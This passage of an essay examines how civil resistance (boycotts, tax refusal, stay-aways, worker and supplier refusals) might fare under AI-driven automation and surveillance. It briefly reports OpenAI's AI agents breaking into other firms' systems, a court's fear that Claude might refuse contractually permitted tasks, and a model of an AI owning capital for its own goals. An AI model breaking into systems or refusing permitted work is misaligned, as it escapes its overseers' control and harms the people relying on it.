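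Adaptation also has a drawback for resisters, which Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss less. When dissidents move from public posts to private chats, they hide from potential supporters as well as the police. In Kuran's example, the second person cannot join the first if she doesn't know he is protesting. Surveillance can therefore stop a campaign from growing even when it fails to identify anyone.

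Fear also distorts the data. If people publicly praise a government they dislike, a system that learns from what they say may wrongly classify them as loyal. More public statements would not correct this error, but records of private conversations or of what people read might.

Local officials can also manipulate the results, suppressing alerts if their superiors want calm or exaggerating them if their superiors want vigilance. Surveillance companies may overstate how well their systems work. Weber expects AI to reduce manipulation by officials in China, because leaders in Beijing will be able to look directly at camera feeds without waiting for local reports. That should make a riot harder to conceal, but cameras show much less about what people at home think of the government. Weber also points out a political risk. Beijing has long tolerated complaints against local officials because they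 draw blame away from national leaders. Those leaders will find it harder to plead ignorance if everyone believes they can see everything.

Governments benefit when people overestimate surveillance, because those people censor themselves without further police effort. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They advise opponents to publicise the surveillance systems' failures. This could well reduce fear, but *AI-tocracy* suggests that some of the systems' power is real, so organisers who told people that facial recognition did not work could get them imprisoned.

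### What AI can do for organisers

Chenoweth directs the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, which brought together organisers, researchers and technologists in December 2024 and again a year later to discuss how movements could use AI. The report of the first meeting is mostly proposals. Chenoweth describes how AI might map a regime's pillars of support, track the police during a protest, detect fake accounts, adapt messages to different audiences and rehearse a government's likely responses.

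Participants also suggested using AI to identify infiltrators, but movements would then face their own calibration dilemma. In a movement of 10,000 people with ten infiltrators, a 99 percent accurate system would falsely accuse about 100 loyal members. Those accusations could damage a movement that relies on trust more than the infiltrators would.

The report's one substantial example of AI in use comes from Russia, where activists used it to examine video from polling stations in the 2018 presidential election. The software counted people entering, voting and leaving, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists find likely cases of ballot stuffing. The method depended on footage from the government, which, according to a participant, then stopped releasing it.

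*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) mentions a chatbot "candidate" that activists in Belarus created to protest limits on the opposition. In Venezuela, AI newscasters reported on repression during the 2024 crackdown. The police can't arrest a synthetic presenter, so technology that might help a state replace disobedient journalists can also protect journalists.

Organisers have also tried chatbots that answer potential supporters, suggest an action and later check whether they took it. Organisers were surprised by how many people responded well despite knowing they were talking to a machine. Nobody has yet shown that the chatbots bring more people to a protest or make a campaign more likely to succeed. The lab planned a rigorous evaluation of the most promising tools for autumn and winter 2026.

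AI can also put organisers at risk. A chatbot may invent facts or praise an activist's dangerous plan. A movement that stores its plans with an AI company may expose them to surveillance, and an internet shutdown would cut off any tool that doesn't run on the organisers' own devices. Participants in both meetings wanted people to stay in charge of strategy.

### Easier mobilisation and weaker organisation

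Chenoweth and colleagues worry that AI may repeat a problem seen with social media, which can gather crowds without much local organising and leave movements "broad and brittle rather than deep and resilient". They cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the tedious work of preparing a protest also teaches people to make decisions together and trust one another. A movement that can gather a large crowd without that work may not know what to do when the government refuses to give in.

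As a hypothetical example, suppose two movements each bring out 100,000 people, one with 2,000 organisers and the other with 50 organisers and a chatbot. If the police arrest 40 organisers in each, the first loses 2 percent of its organisers and the second loses 80 percent.

The chatbot might partly make up for the arrests, because it could go on sending messages. But it couldn't stop an angry marcher from throwing a stone, or vouch for a stranger who wanted to join. It also couldn't replace the personal contacts Otpor had with soldiers and police. If software took over the routine jobs in a movement, fewer newcomers might learn to organise.

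AI could also strengthen organisation if people used the time it saved to visit neighbours and workplaces. Chenoweth and colleagues think both effects are possible and that it will be hard to predict which will be larger. The answer may depend on the method of resistance. Someone who joins a march may need only a time and a place, but a striker may lose weeks of wages and will want to know who will help with the rent.

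## Boycotts, tax refusal and stay-aways

People can stop buying, withhold taxes or stay at home without holding a post that the ruler depends on. Millions can therefore take part, including people who have lost their jobs to machines. But these methods work only if the target loses something it can't easily replace, and that loss differs a good deal among the three.

### Boycotts

In a boycott, customers withhold their money from a seller. The seller loses income first, followed by its staff and suppliers. The effect can start on the first day, because a café or a bus company never gets back the sales it missed. To limit the damage, the seller can look for other customers, charge the remaining ones more, or wait for the boycotters to run out of alternatives.

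Black residents of Port Elizabeth, South Africa, were unusually well placed to boycott white-owned businesses when they stopped shopping there in July 1985. Apartheid laws had kept white shopkeepers out of the Black townships, so they could not open shops where their customers lived. Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Boycotts* reports that more than 80 percent of the city centre's income came from Black shoppers. The organisers wanted troops out of the townships and an end to segregation. Shopkeepers could not grant these demands, but The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's black boycott takes hold* describes a plan to hurt white businesses enough that their owners would put pressure on the government.

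Observers reported complete compliance at the start, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The first half of the plan worked, and by September shop owners were urging the government to meet the boycotters' demands. In November the organisers agreed to suspend the boycott until March if the shop owners got detained Black leaders released. The truce also suited the organisers, because Christmas shopping would have tested people's commitment. By April the government had lifted the state of emergency but met none of the other main demands, so the boycott resumed. It lasted until 12 June 1986, when the government declared a new emergency and arrested thousands of people.

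The boycotters also needed somewhere else to shop, so they relied on Black traders in the townships, and the police understood this. They detained five Black businessmen near Johannesburg and closed their shops. *Workers and the Politics of Consumer Boycotts*, an article written during the campaign, reports that police in Daveyton stopped delivery trucks from reaching township stores. It also describes young enforcers in another township, Crossroads, forcing people to eat raw meat and detergent they had bought, so high compliance did not always mean willing support.

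Port Elizabeth's shoppers had this leverage even though 70 percent of the city's Black population was unemployed, according to the Los Angeles Times. This matters for forecasts about AI because people who lose their jobs keep some power as customers as long as money still reaches their household from a relative, a pension or the state.

In Montgomery, Alabama, the bus company gave in before the government did. Black passengers made up about three-quarters of the city's bus riders, and 90 percent of Black residents stayed off the buses on 5 December 1955, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*. If Black riders stayed away at that rate and white riders rode as usual, the company lost about 68 percent of its passengers. A newspaper report quoted by Black Quotidian put the loss at about $3,000 a day. In January the city let the company raise adult fares from 10 to 15 cents,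 according to press coverage reproduced by the Center for Civic Education. Even at the higher fare, the remaining riders would have brought in only about 49 percent of the company's earlier fare revenue.

In April 1956 Montgomery's bus company announced that it would stop enforcing segregation, and the city went to court to make it continue. City officials had less reason than the company to give in because the city was not losing the fares. However, *The Economic Effects of the Montgomery Bus Boycott*, by Jenkins, Whitfield and Johnson, concludes that the boycott reduced the city's revenue and raised its spending on police and fire services. Black residents kept up the boycott for 13 months, using a carpool of about 300 cars, until a Supreme Court ruling ended segregation on the buses. The boycott maintained pressure and drew national attention, but the legal change came through a lawsuit.

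### Measuring a boycott: Tesla

Sales can fall for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much damage a boycott has done. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of Elon Musk's politics on Tesla's American sales. Its estimate includes every buyer his politics put off, most of whom had probably not joined any organised campaign.

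Researchers compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. They looked at how many new Teslas were sold each month for every 10,000 registered vehicles. Before the purchase, the estimated gap between an entirely Democratic county and an entirely Republican one grew by about 0.15 Teslas each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 each month. After two and a half years, the gap was about six Teslas a month smaller than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose by almost exactly the same amount, so buyers seem to have switched brands rather than given up on buying a car.

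From this and a second method, Gillingham and colleagues estimate that Tesla lost between 1 and 1.26 million sales by April 2025, equal to 67 to 83 percent of what it actually sold. Industry analysts interviewed for Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical, and a rough check suggests why. The estimate implies that Tesla's sales in early 2025 would have been two and a half times as high without Musk's politics. Industry figures put its American sales that quarter at about 128,000 cars, so it would have sold 320,000, a pace of nearly 1.3 million a year. Its best year had been about 650,000. Tesla also had ageing models and new competitors, and if these reduced sales to Democrats more than to Republicans, the method would attribute some of that loss to Musk. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. The evidence that buyers in Democratic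 areas switched away from Tesla is convincing, but the estimate of total lost sales may well be too high.

Even a loss of half that size would be serious for a carmaker. The effect on Musk is less clear. He cut back his government work in spring 2025, after Tesla's quarterly profit fell by 71 percent, but his temporary post was due to end around then anyway. That November, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to about $1 trillion.

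### Firms that households can't reach

Tesla was exposed because households buy its cars and can easily buy another make. If a fifth of all households boycott a firm that gets 90 percent of its revenue from households, the firm loses 18 percent of its total revenue. A firm that rents out computing power and gets 5 percent of its revenue from households would lose 1 percent in the same boycott.

Some firms sell both to households and to companies and governments. In 2024 Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing to companies and governments, brought in 17 percent of the group's sales but 58 percent of its operating profit. A family that stops shopping at Amazon does not reduce the income from those contracts, and it cannot easily find out which of the other shops, banks and public offices it uses run on Amazon's computers. The business customers could leave, but they may have signed contracts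 lasting years, and moving their software elsewhere is slower than choosing another shop. If the ruler is himself a large customer, he can also make up what the firm loses.

The companies that sell AI to a government may therefore be harder to boycott than those that sell trainers or coffee. AI could also leave boycotters with less to spend. Montgomery's buses depended on poorer customers, but Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for about half of consumer spending. If income from AI went mainly to company owners, most of the population could join a boycott and still withhold only a modest share of sales.

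The police can arrest a boycott's organisers and trace payments, but even better surveillance would not show whether a person who buys nothing is boycotting or only short of money. *Black boycott bites*, an account of a 1989 boycott in the South African mining town of Carltonville, notes that the country's emergency rules made it a crime to organise one. Yet 53 percent of the 139 businesses surveyed there said their sales had fallen by 40 percent or more. The boycott also risked harming the shoppers, since nearly half the businesses planned to lay off staff.

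### Could an economy run without human buyers?

Some people argue that the public will always have leverage because companies will always need customers. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at about 70 percent of the country's output. If consumers lost their wages to AI and nothing replaced that income, most firms would lose sales. RIETI's *Economics in the Age of AI* points out that a company can raise its own profits by cutting staff, but if most companies do it, demand weakens for all of them.

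Imas gives an extreme example of this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, set on an imaginary island. Machines there can gather 10,000 coconuts and fish, and the workers they replaced have no income. Each of the ten owners wants only ten coconuts and ten fish, or 200 items in all, so the machines are idle 98 percent of the time. This result depends on the owners having no other use for the machines. If they wanted rockets or more machines, output could keep growing while the former workers starved.

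Wartime and investment booms show how far household spending can fall as a share of the economy. In 1944 American households bought only about half of national output, because the government bought most of the rest for the war. Chinese households have bought around 40 percent in recent years, while investment has been very high. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* argues that human consumption is not essential to an economy, but notes that periods of growth led by investment and government spending in America, the Soviet Union and China all ended. In each case people still did the work and had to eat, so these examples don't show that the share could fall close to zero.

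Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, model an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital and uses part of the output for its own goals, which people neither share nor benefit from. In one of their examples, 100 units of capital become 120 after a year, after subtracting what the AI uses for its own goals. Under the simplest assumptions about human preferences, the best tax rate for people is 4 percent. The government then takes 4.8 units for people to live on, and the remaining 115.2 go into next year's production, so the economy grows by about 15 percent a year. If people refused to spend their 4.8 units, production would carry on as before.

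So an economy could in principle run without human buyers, provided that some owner, government or machine wants the output and can pay for it. This conclusion comes from a model, and nobody has observed such an economy. But most boycotts threaten one seller, and they work as long as that seller needs households, however small a share of the whole economy households make up. Tesla's lost buyers bought other cars, so total spending hardly changed. A ruler would have reason to worry about total spending only if people stopped buying from everyone at once.

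### Tax refusal

Tax refusal withholds money directly from the government. It usually takes effect more slowly than a boycott, because the authorities have to send a bill, wait for the deadline and pursue the debt before they know how much they have lost. They can then seize property, borrow, or raise a different tax.

Britain's poll tax shows all of this. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced it in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in April 1990, to replace a local property tax. Nearly every adult in an area owed the same amount, whether they lived in a mansion or a rented room. The average bill in England was about £363, though the government had forecast £278. Councils had to collect the tax from each person, including tenants who moved often and had never received a local tax bill.

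Campaigners estimated that as many as 18 million people, or about two adults in five, didn't pay Britain's poll tax, though such totals mix people who refused on principle with those who were late or couldn't afford it. Councils had to take non-payers to court before they could send bailiffs or have the money deducted from wages or benefits. On the Isle of Wight in June 1990, one of the first mass hearings collapsed because the council had sent its reminders too late. Councils also had to cover unpaid bills by cutting services or charging their other residents more.

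Non-payment did little damage to public finances. The poll tax supplied perhaps a twentieth of public revenue, so if a fifth of it went unpaid, the government lost about 1 percent of its income. The political damage was much greater. The Conservatives were losing by-elections, a large demonstration in London in March 1990 ended in a riot, and the tax was one of the reasons Conservative MPs turned against Thatcher that November. In March 1991 her successor announced that he would abolish it. His government had just cut every bill by £140 and paid for this by raising value added tax, a sales tax, from 15 to 17.5 percent. People could not refuse the sales tax as easily, because shops collected it.

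The refusers won because MPs feared losing their seats. People in Beit Sahour, a Palestinian town of about 12,000 in the occupied West Bank, had no vote in the government that taxed them. Many of them ran workshops and small businesses, so no employer deducted their tax. During the uprising that began in 1987, they refused to pay it to the Israeli military authorities. In September 1989 the army sealed off the town for about six weeks, cut the telephone lines and took machinery, furniture and other goods from some 350 families. Most residents kept refusing to pay, but the occupation continued.

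The operation probably cost Israel more than the town's taxes were worth, and was presumably meant as a warning to other towns. Seizing furniture to cover unpaid taxes takes trucks, soldiers and weeks of work. If the residents' money had been in bank accounts that the authorities controlled, a few clerks could have taken it.

### Taxes that people never get to refuse

Most taxpayers today are less able to refuse than people in Beit Sahour were, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Employers deduct income tax and social insurance before they pay wages. The United States introduced this for income tax in 1943 and Britain in 1944, using paper records. Shops add sales taxes to their prices and pass the money to the government. An employee who wants to refuse needs the employer's cooperation, and a shopper can refuse only by buying less or buying from someone who doesn't declare the sale.

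The table gives approximate shares of revenue. The OECD column is an average across member countries and covers all levels of government.

| Source of tax revenue | OECD average, 2022 | US federal government, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 24% | 51% |
| Social insurance contributions | 25% | 33% |
| Goods and services, including customs duties | 31% | 6% |
| Company profits | 12% | 9% |
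| Property and everything else | 8% | 2% |

Income tax also falls on pensions and investments, so the first two rows slightly overstate what comes from wages. Still, the average OECD government gets about 80 percent of its tax revenue from what people earn and spend. If 10 percent of people refused to pay and the government could not recover the money, it would lose 8 percent of its revenue. If automation reduced that share to 20 percent, with companies paying the rest, the same refusal would cost the government 2 percent.

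Tax withholding can have just as large an effect. Suppose people pay only a quarter of their tax directly, while employers and shops collect the rest.

| Revenue that comes from people | Part of it that people hand over themselves | Revenue lost if 10% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 8% |
| 20% | All | 2% |
| 80% | A quarter | 2% |
| 20% | A quarter | 0.5% |

A country can therefore make tax refusal nearly harmless without automating any work. AI would also speed up enforcement. Software could match bank records to tax bills, detect undeclared sales and prepare thousands of court cases in a day, so refusers could no longer count on overwhelming the clerks. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept Deanna Amato's tax refund using much simpler technology. The figures also depend on refusers owing an average amount. In the United States, the top 1 percent of earners pay about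 40 percent of federal income tax, so refusal by the rich would cost the government far more, though they seldom organise it.

### Taxing AI instead of people

If wages shrink, governments will need other sources of income. Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what a wage tax can raise, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give as a share of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

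Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back paid work when taxes rise. With *ε* at 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when capital's share is 40 percent, 18 percent when it is 80 percent, and 5 percent when it is 95 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that while people still buy most of what the economy produces, governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves. Taxing the computers or robots that companies use in production would discourage investment. If AI systems later kept most of the output for their own purposes, a consumption tax would miss it, so Korinek and Lockwood say governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

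Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" for the first stage. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process and companies bill by. At a rate of 10 percent, the AI company would pay the government $10 on a customer's $100 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax due. If it could not verify the count, it would apply an average rate for that kind of model. If that also failed, inspectors would examine the system from the inside. Businesses that use AI to serve other businesses would be exempt.

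For resisters, the important difference between these taxes is who ends up paying. A tax on household AI use would leave the government dependent on what people buy. Households couldn't withhold the tax, because the AI company would pay it, but they could avoid it by cancelling the service or running a model on their own computers, a gap that Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved. A tax on computing power or AI-owned capital would bring in money regardless of what households did. It would do the most to fund public services after wages collapsed, but it would also leave the government least dependent on ordinary taxpayers.

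Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and argue that governments should introduce the new taxes early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Early legislation might secure generous spending for a time, but a later government could still notice that it no longer needed most citizens' money.

### Stay-aways

In a stay-away, people refuse to leave home. They stop working, shopping and appearing in public all at once, which puts pressure on employers, shops and the government from the first morning. Staying home also protects them from being shot in the street. A stay-away can usually last only as long as people can manage without wages and food.

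On 5 and 6 November 1984, unions and student groups called a stay-away in the Transvaal, South Africa's industrial heartland. Estimates of the number of workers who took part range from 300,000 to 800,000, and about 400,000 school pupils also stayed away. Their demands included the withdrawal of troops and police from the townships. The government arrested organisers, and Sasol, a company that made petrol from coal, dismissed about 6,000 workers. It could do this because many people were looking for work, though it later rehired many of the strikers. Some unions tried to put pressure on employers at less risk to their members. In 1989 union leaders who were threatening to refuse overtime forecast that doing so for four weeks could cut industrial output by a fifth, according to the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africans Protest; Unions Launch Boycott*.

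Sudan's opposition turned to a stay-away when gathering had become too dangerous. On 3 June 2019 security forces killed more than 100 people while clearing a protest camp in Khartoum, and the generals then cut off the internet. From 9 June most shops and banks in the capital stayed shut and the streets were nearly empty. The organisers suspended the action after three days, when an Ethiopian mediator announced that the two sides would resume talks. Huge marches followed on 30 June, and in July the generals agreed to share power. The stay-away was only one source of pressure, along with the marches and foreign mediation. The army took back full control in 2021.

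### What stops when people stay at home

Chenoweth suggests using the covid lockdowns to gauge what a stay-away could do, because they showed that people staying at home can shut down an economy. Britain's output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level. According to first estimates, output fell in April alone by nearly 90 percent in hotels and restaurants, 40 percent in construction and 24 percent in manufacturing.

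A full stay-away would cut output more than a lockdown does, but it would be harder to bring about. About a third of British workers had jobs that officials classed as essential, such as nursing, food supply and power, and most of them kept working during lockdown. Almost half of those in work did at least some of it from home. If both groups had stopped, output would have fallen by far more than a quarter. But the government had told the whole country to stay in, and it paid the wages of millions of people who couldn't work, support that no opposition movement can offer.

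Short stay-aways also do less economic damage than people might expect from the empty streets. A three-day stay-away that cuts output by a quarter loses three-quarters of one day's production, or about 0.2 percent of a year's. Factories and shops may make up some of that the following week. A government can easily survive such a loss, so the threat is mostly that people will stay away again for longer, or that key workers will not come back.

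AI would first reduce the disruption caused when office workers stay away. In 2020 people kept office work going from home, so a stay-away would have to persuade them to stop working as well as stay home. If software did the work, it would continue without them. Construction sites, kitchens and hospital wards would still stop if their workers stayed away, as long as robots lagged behind software.

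The work likely to remain human longest includes nursing, childcare, plumbing, building repairs, and maintenance in places that vary too much for a standard robot. Some of this work is urgent. Patients need nurses within hours, and when nurseries close, parents in other jobs have to stay home the same day. A broken power line may be urgent or may wait, depending on what it supplies. Hairdressing may stay human for just as long, but a ruler could do without it for a year. A stay-away in a partly automated economy would therefore depend less on how many people stayed home than on whether workers in the urgent jobs joined in. They may find this hard, since patients and children would be the first to suffer, rather than the ruler.

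If machines did nearly everything, a ruler would lose little when people stayed at home. He might even prefer it, since people indoors cannot block a road or appeal to the police, and empty streets look much the same whether people are defying him or obeying a curfew.

### Living on payments that can be cut off

People who live on state payments can lose their income for using any of these methods. Government payments already made up about 18 percent of Americans' personal income in 2022, up from about 8 percent in 1970. The share would rise much further if AI took most jobs and governments replaced the lost wages.

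Governments have used this kind of power before. During the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the government cut the benefits of strikers' families by about £15 a week, on the false assumption that the union was giving them strike pay. In February 2022 the Canadian government ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in truckers' protests against covid rules, without first going to court. The banks froze more than 200 accounts within days. Neither government needed AI to do this, but software that could identify participants and stop their payments the same evening would make such measures easier to carry out.

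Consumption taxes would give people who live on government payments less leverage than revenue figures suggest. Suppose a government pays someone $1,000 a month and charges a 20 percent sales tax. The person spends all of it, $833 on goods and $167 on tax. If they join a boycott and buy nothing for a month, the government loses $167. But if it responds by stopping that month's payment, it saves $1,000. It would then be $833 better off than before the boycott, even if it got most of its revenue from consumption taxes.

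The threat to cut off payments is most credible against small groups. Cutting off 10,000 protesters would give everyone else a good reason to stay quiet, but if the government did this to ten million people, they would be hungry and have nothing more to lose by protesting, and some might be relatives of the police. Payments would be harder to use this way if they were universal, unconditional and protected by strong courts. Broad ownership of AI companies, which Korinek and Lockwood discuss as a way of sharing the gains, might also give the government less leverage, because dividends do not depend on an official's approval each month, though a government that can freeze bank accounts can also freeze shares.

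### The three methods compared

In the table, partial automation means AI does most office work, while people still do most physical work and earn most of their own income. Near-complete automation means machines do almost all work and most people live on payments from the state. Nobody has observed near-complete automation, so the judgments in that column follow from the assumptions beside them.

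| Method | Partial automation | Near-complete automation | Assumption behind the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Strong against firms that sell to households and have rivals; weak against firms that supply governments and businesses | Can still ruin a consumer brand, but takes little from the ruler | Partial: people keep their incomes. Near-complete: companies, machines and the state buy most of the output |
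| Tax refusal | Weak where employers and shops collect the tax; stronger where people pay it themselves or can vote the government out | Costs the government almost nothing | Partial: wages and spending still supply most revenue. Near-complete: taxes on AI supply most of it, and banks obey orders to seize money |
| Stay-away | Strong for as long as nurses, carers and repair workers join and households can live without wages | Weak, and may suit a ruler who wants empty streets | Partial: robots lag behind software. Near-complete: robots do the urgent physical work, and the state can stop people's payments |

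## The people, firms and machines that automated rule depends on

A ruler who could ignore boycotts, tax refusal and stay-aways would still need people to supply, power and repair his machines. These suppliers would be pillars of support in the same sense that Helvey applies the term to the police and civil service. But there are far fewer of them, and many are abroad, where neither the ruler nor his opponents can easily reach them.

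### What an automated state needs

The sizes in the table are rough, because companies seldom publish how many people a particular service depends on.

| Input | Who supplies it | How easily a ruler could replace them | Who could put pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. Together they employ well over 100,000 people | Very hard for years, but installed chips keep working | Their own governments, the US government and their staff |
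| Data centres | A few dozen large operators. A big site may need over a thousand builders, then one or two hundred permanent staff | Planned sites can move; running ones are hard to replace quickly | Neighbours, local councils and building workers |
| Electricity | The local utility, its control room and its fuel suppliers | Hard on the day; easier once a site has its own power plant | Power workers, regulators and other customers |
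| Cloud contracts | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about three-fifths of the world market | Possible, but moving can take weeks or years | Staff, shareholders, journalists and other customers |
| Model developers | Perhaps a dozen firms near the frontier, with several thousand researchers | Fairly easy while rivals compete | Staff, investors and governments |
| Maintenance staff | Dozens of technicians at each site, and specialists from the manufacturers | Technicians within months; specialists more slowly | Unions, colleagues and families |
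| The models | A few models, each running as many copies | Easy for anyone who has the model's files and can retrain it | Whoever controls the training |

Some of these refusals would hurt the ruler much sooner than others. If power workers cut off a data centre, its backup generators would usually have fuel for a day or two. If chip makers stopped selling to him, he could keep using the chips he already had. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted training on 16,384 chips 220 times in 54 days. Even if every interruption had permanently destroyed a chip, which is an exaggeration, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of those chips in a year. A ruler who could tolerate losing a tenth of his computing power would therefore have more than a year to find another supplier.

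A refusal also does little damage if a ruler can buy the same thing from somebody else. Suppose he needs every one of five inputs, and each supplier has a 10 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do.

| Suppliers available for each input | Chance that he loses a given input | Chance that he loses at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 41% |
| Two | 1% | 5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.5% |

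With three suppliers for each input, he faces almost no risk from separate refusals. If the three always acted together, the risk would go back up to 41 percent. Competing firms find it hard to act together, because each can win the business that another turns down.

### Protests that changed a company's decision

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

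The protest changed Google's decision but not the Defense Department's. Other firms did the work, and in 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

An August 2025 investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call found that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft opened a review and found preliminary evidence that supported the reports. On 25 September it disabled some of the cloud and AI services the unit used, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

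Microsoft employees campaigning as No Azure for Apartheid had wanted the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military. Microsoft did not go nearly that far. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* reports that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and Amnesty International notes that the company still supplied other products to the defence ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the investigation and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

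It is hard to say how much the employees contributed. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, mentions pressure from staff, shareholders and human rights groups, but says the press investigation sparked the decision. That investigation relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data during its review, so without the leaks it might not have known what the customer was using its technology for. A few people who leaked documents may have achieved more than a much larger number who protested openly.

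### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused the American government's terms for using its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

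According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and gave it three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

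The two threats suggest that the department could do without Anthropic eventually but not immediately. The department required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was willing to continue, and its chief executive offered to help with a smooth move to another provider so that military operations would not suffer (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The company refused to change the terms but withheld nothing the department was already receiving. The department planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, so it had seven months to find a replacement.

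Two courts disagreed about the punishment. In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request in November.

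The limits were also weaker than the dispute might suggest. The California judge found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model. A supplier in that position can refuse to sign a contract but may never learn that a customer has broken one.

Employees at rival companies tried to stop the government from playing one supplier off against another. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on Google's models. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". In the model above, they were trying to make several suppliers act as one. But TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The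 letters did not stop the department from replacing Claude.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced AI published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive among them. A day later the letter had more than 1,200 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

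The signatories withheld no work, so the letter was protest and persuasion in Sharp's classification. OpenAI supported it in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. A company loses little by supporting tools it may never have to use. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed this to a security incident in which the company's AI agents had broken into other firms' systems. There is no good evidence that the letter caused the pause.

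The letter shows that over a thousand people with scarce skills were willing to sign a common demand, which is useful groundwork for a strike. It is unknown whether they would give up their pay for it. They were also asking for a government to have more control over AI, which might not help if people needed to resist that government.

### Neighbours who don't want a data centre

Local residents have probably obstructed the growth of AI more than its workers have. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026, roughly matching the whole of 2025. In the second quarter this fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, Fortune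 (2026) reports, but only to 843 in the second.

These totals do not separate blocked projects from delayed ones. Opponents change a decision when they get a council to refuse a permit for good, but delaying a project by six months may make no difference to how much computing power exists two years later. Data Center Watch is also part of a consulting firm that advises clients on political risk, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise that risk. S&P Global notes that many projects are still advancing.

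Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to electricity bills, water use and new power lines. They can obstruct the AI industry without having any view on automated government, because councillors and state legislators need their votes. In early 2026 Maine came within one vote in its House of becoming the first state to ban new data centres. But an autocrat could overrule a council, and a data centre that is already running doesn't need a new permit. Some developers are building their own power plants, which would make them less dependent on the workers who run the public grid. Local opposition therefore has the most effect early, while officials still answer to voters and the data centres are unfinished.

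### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

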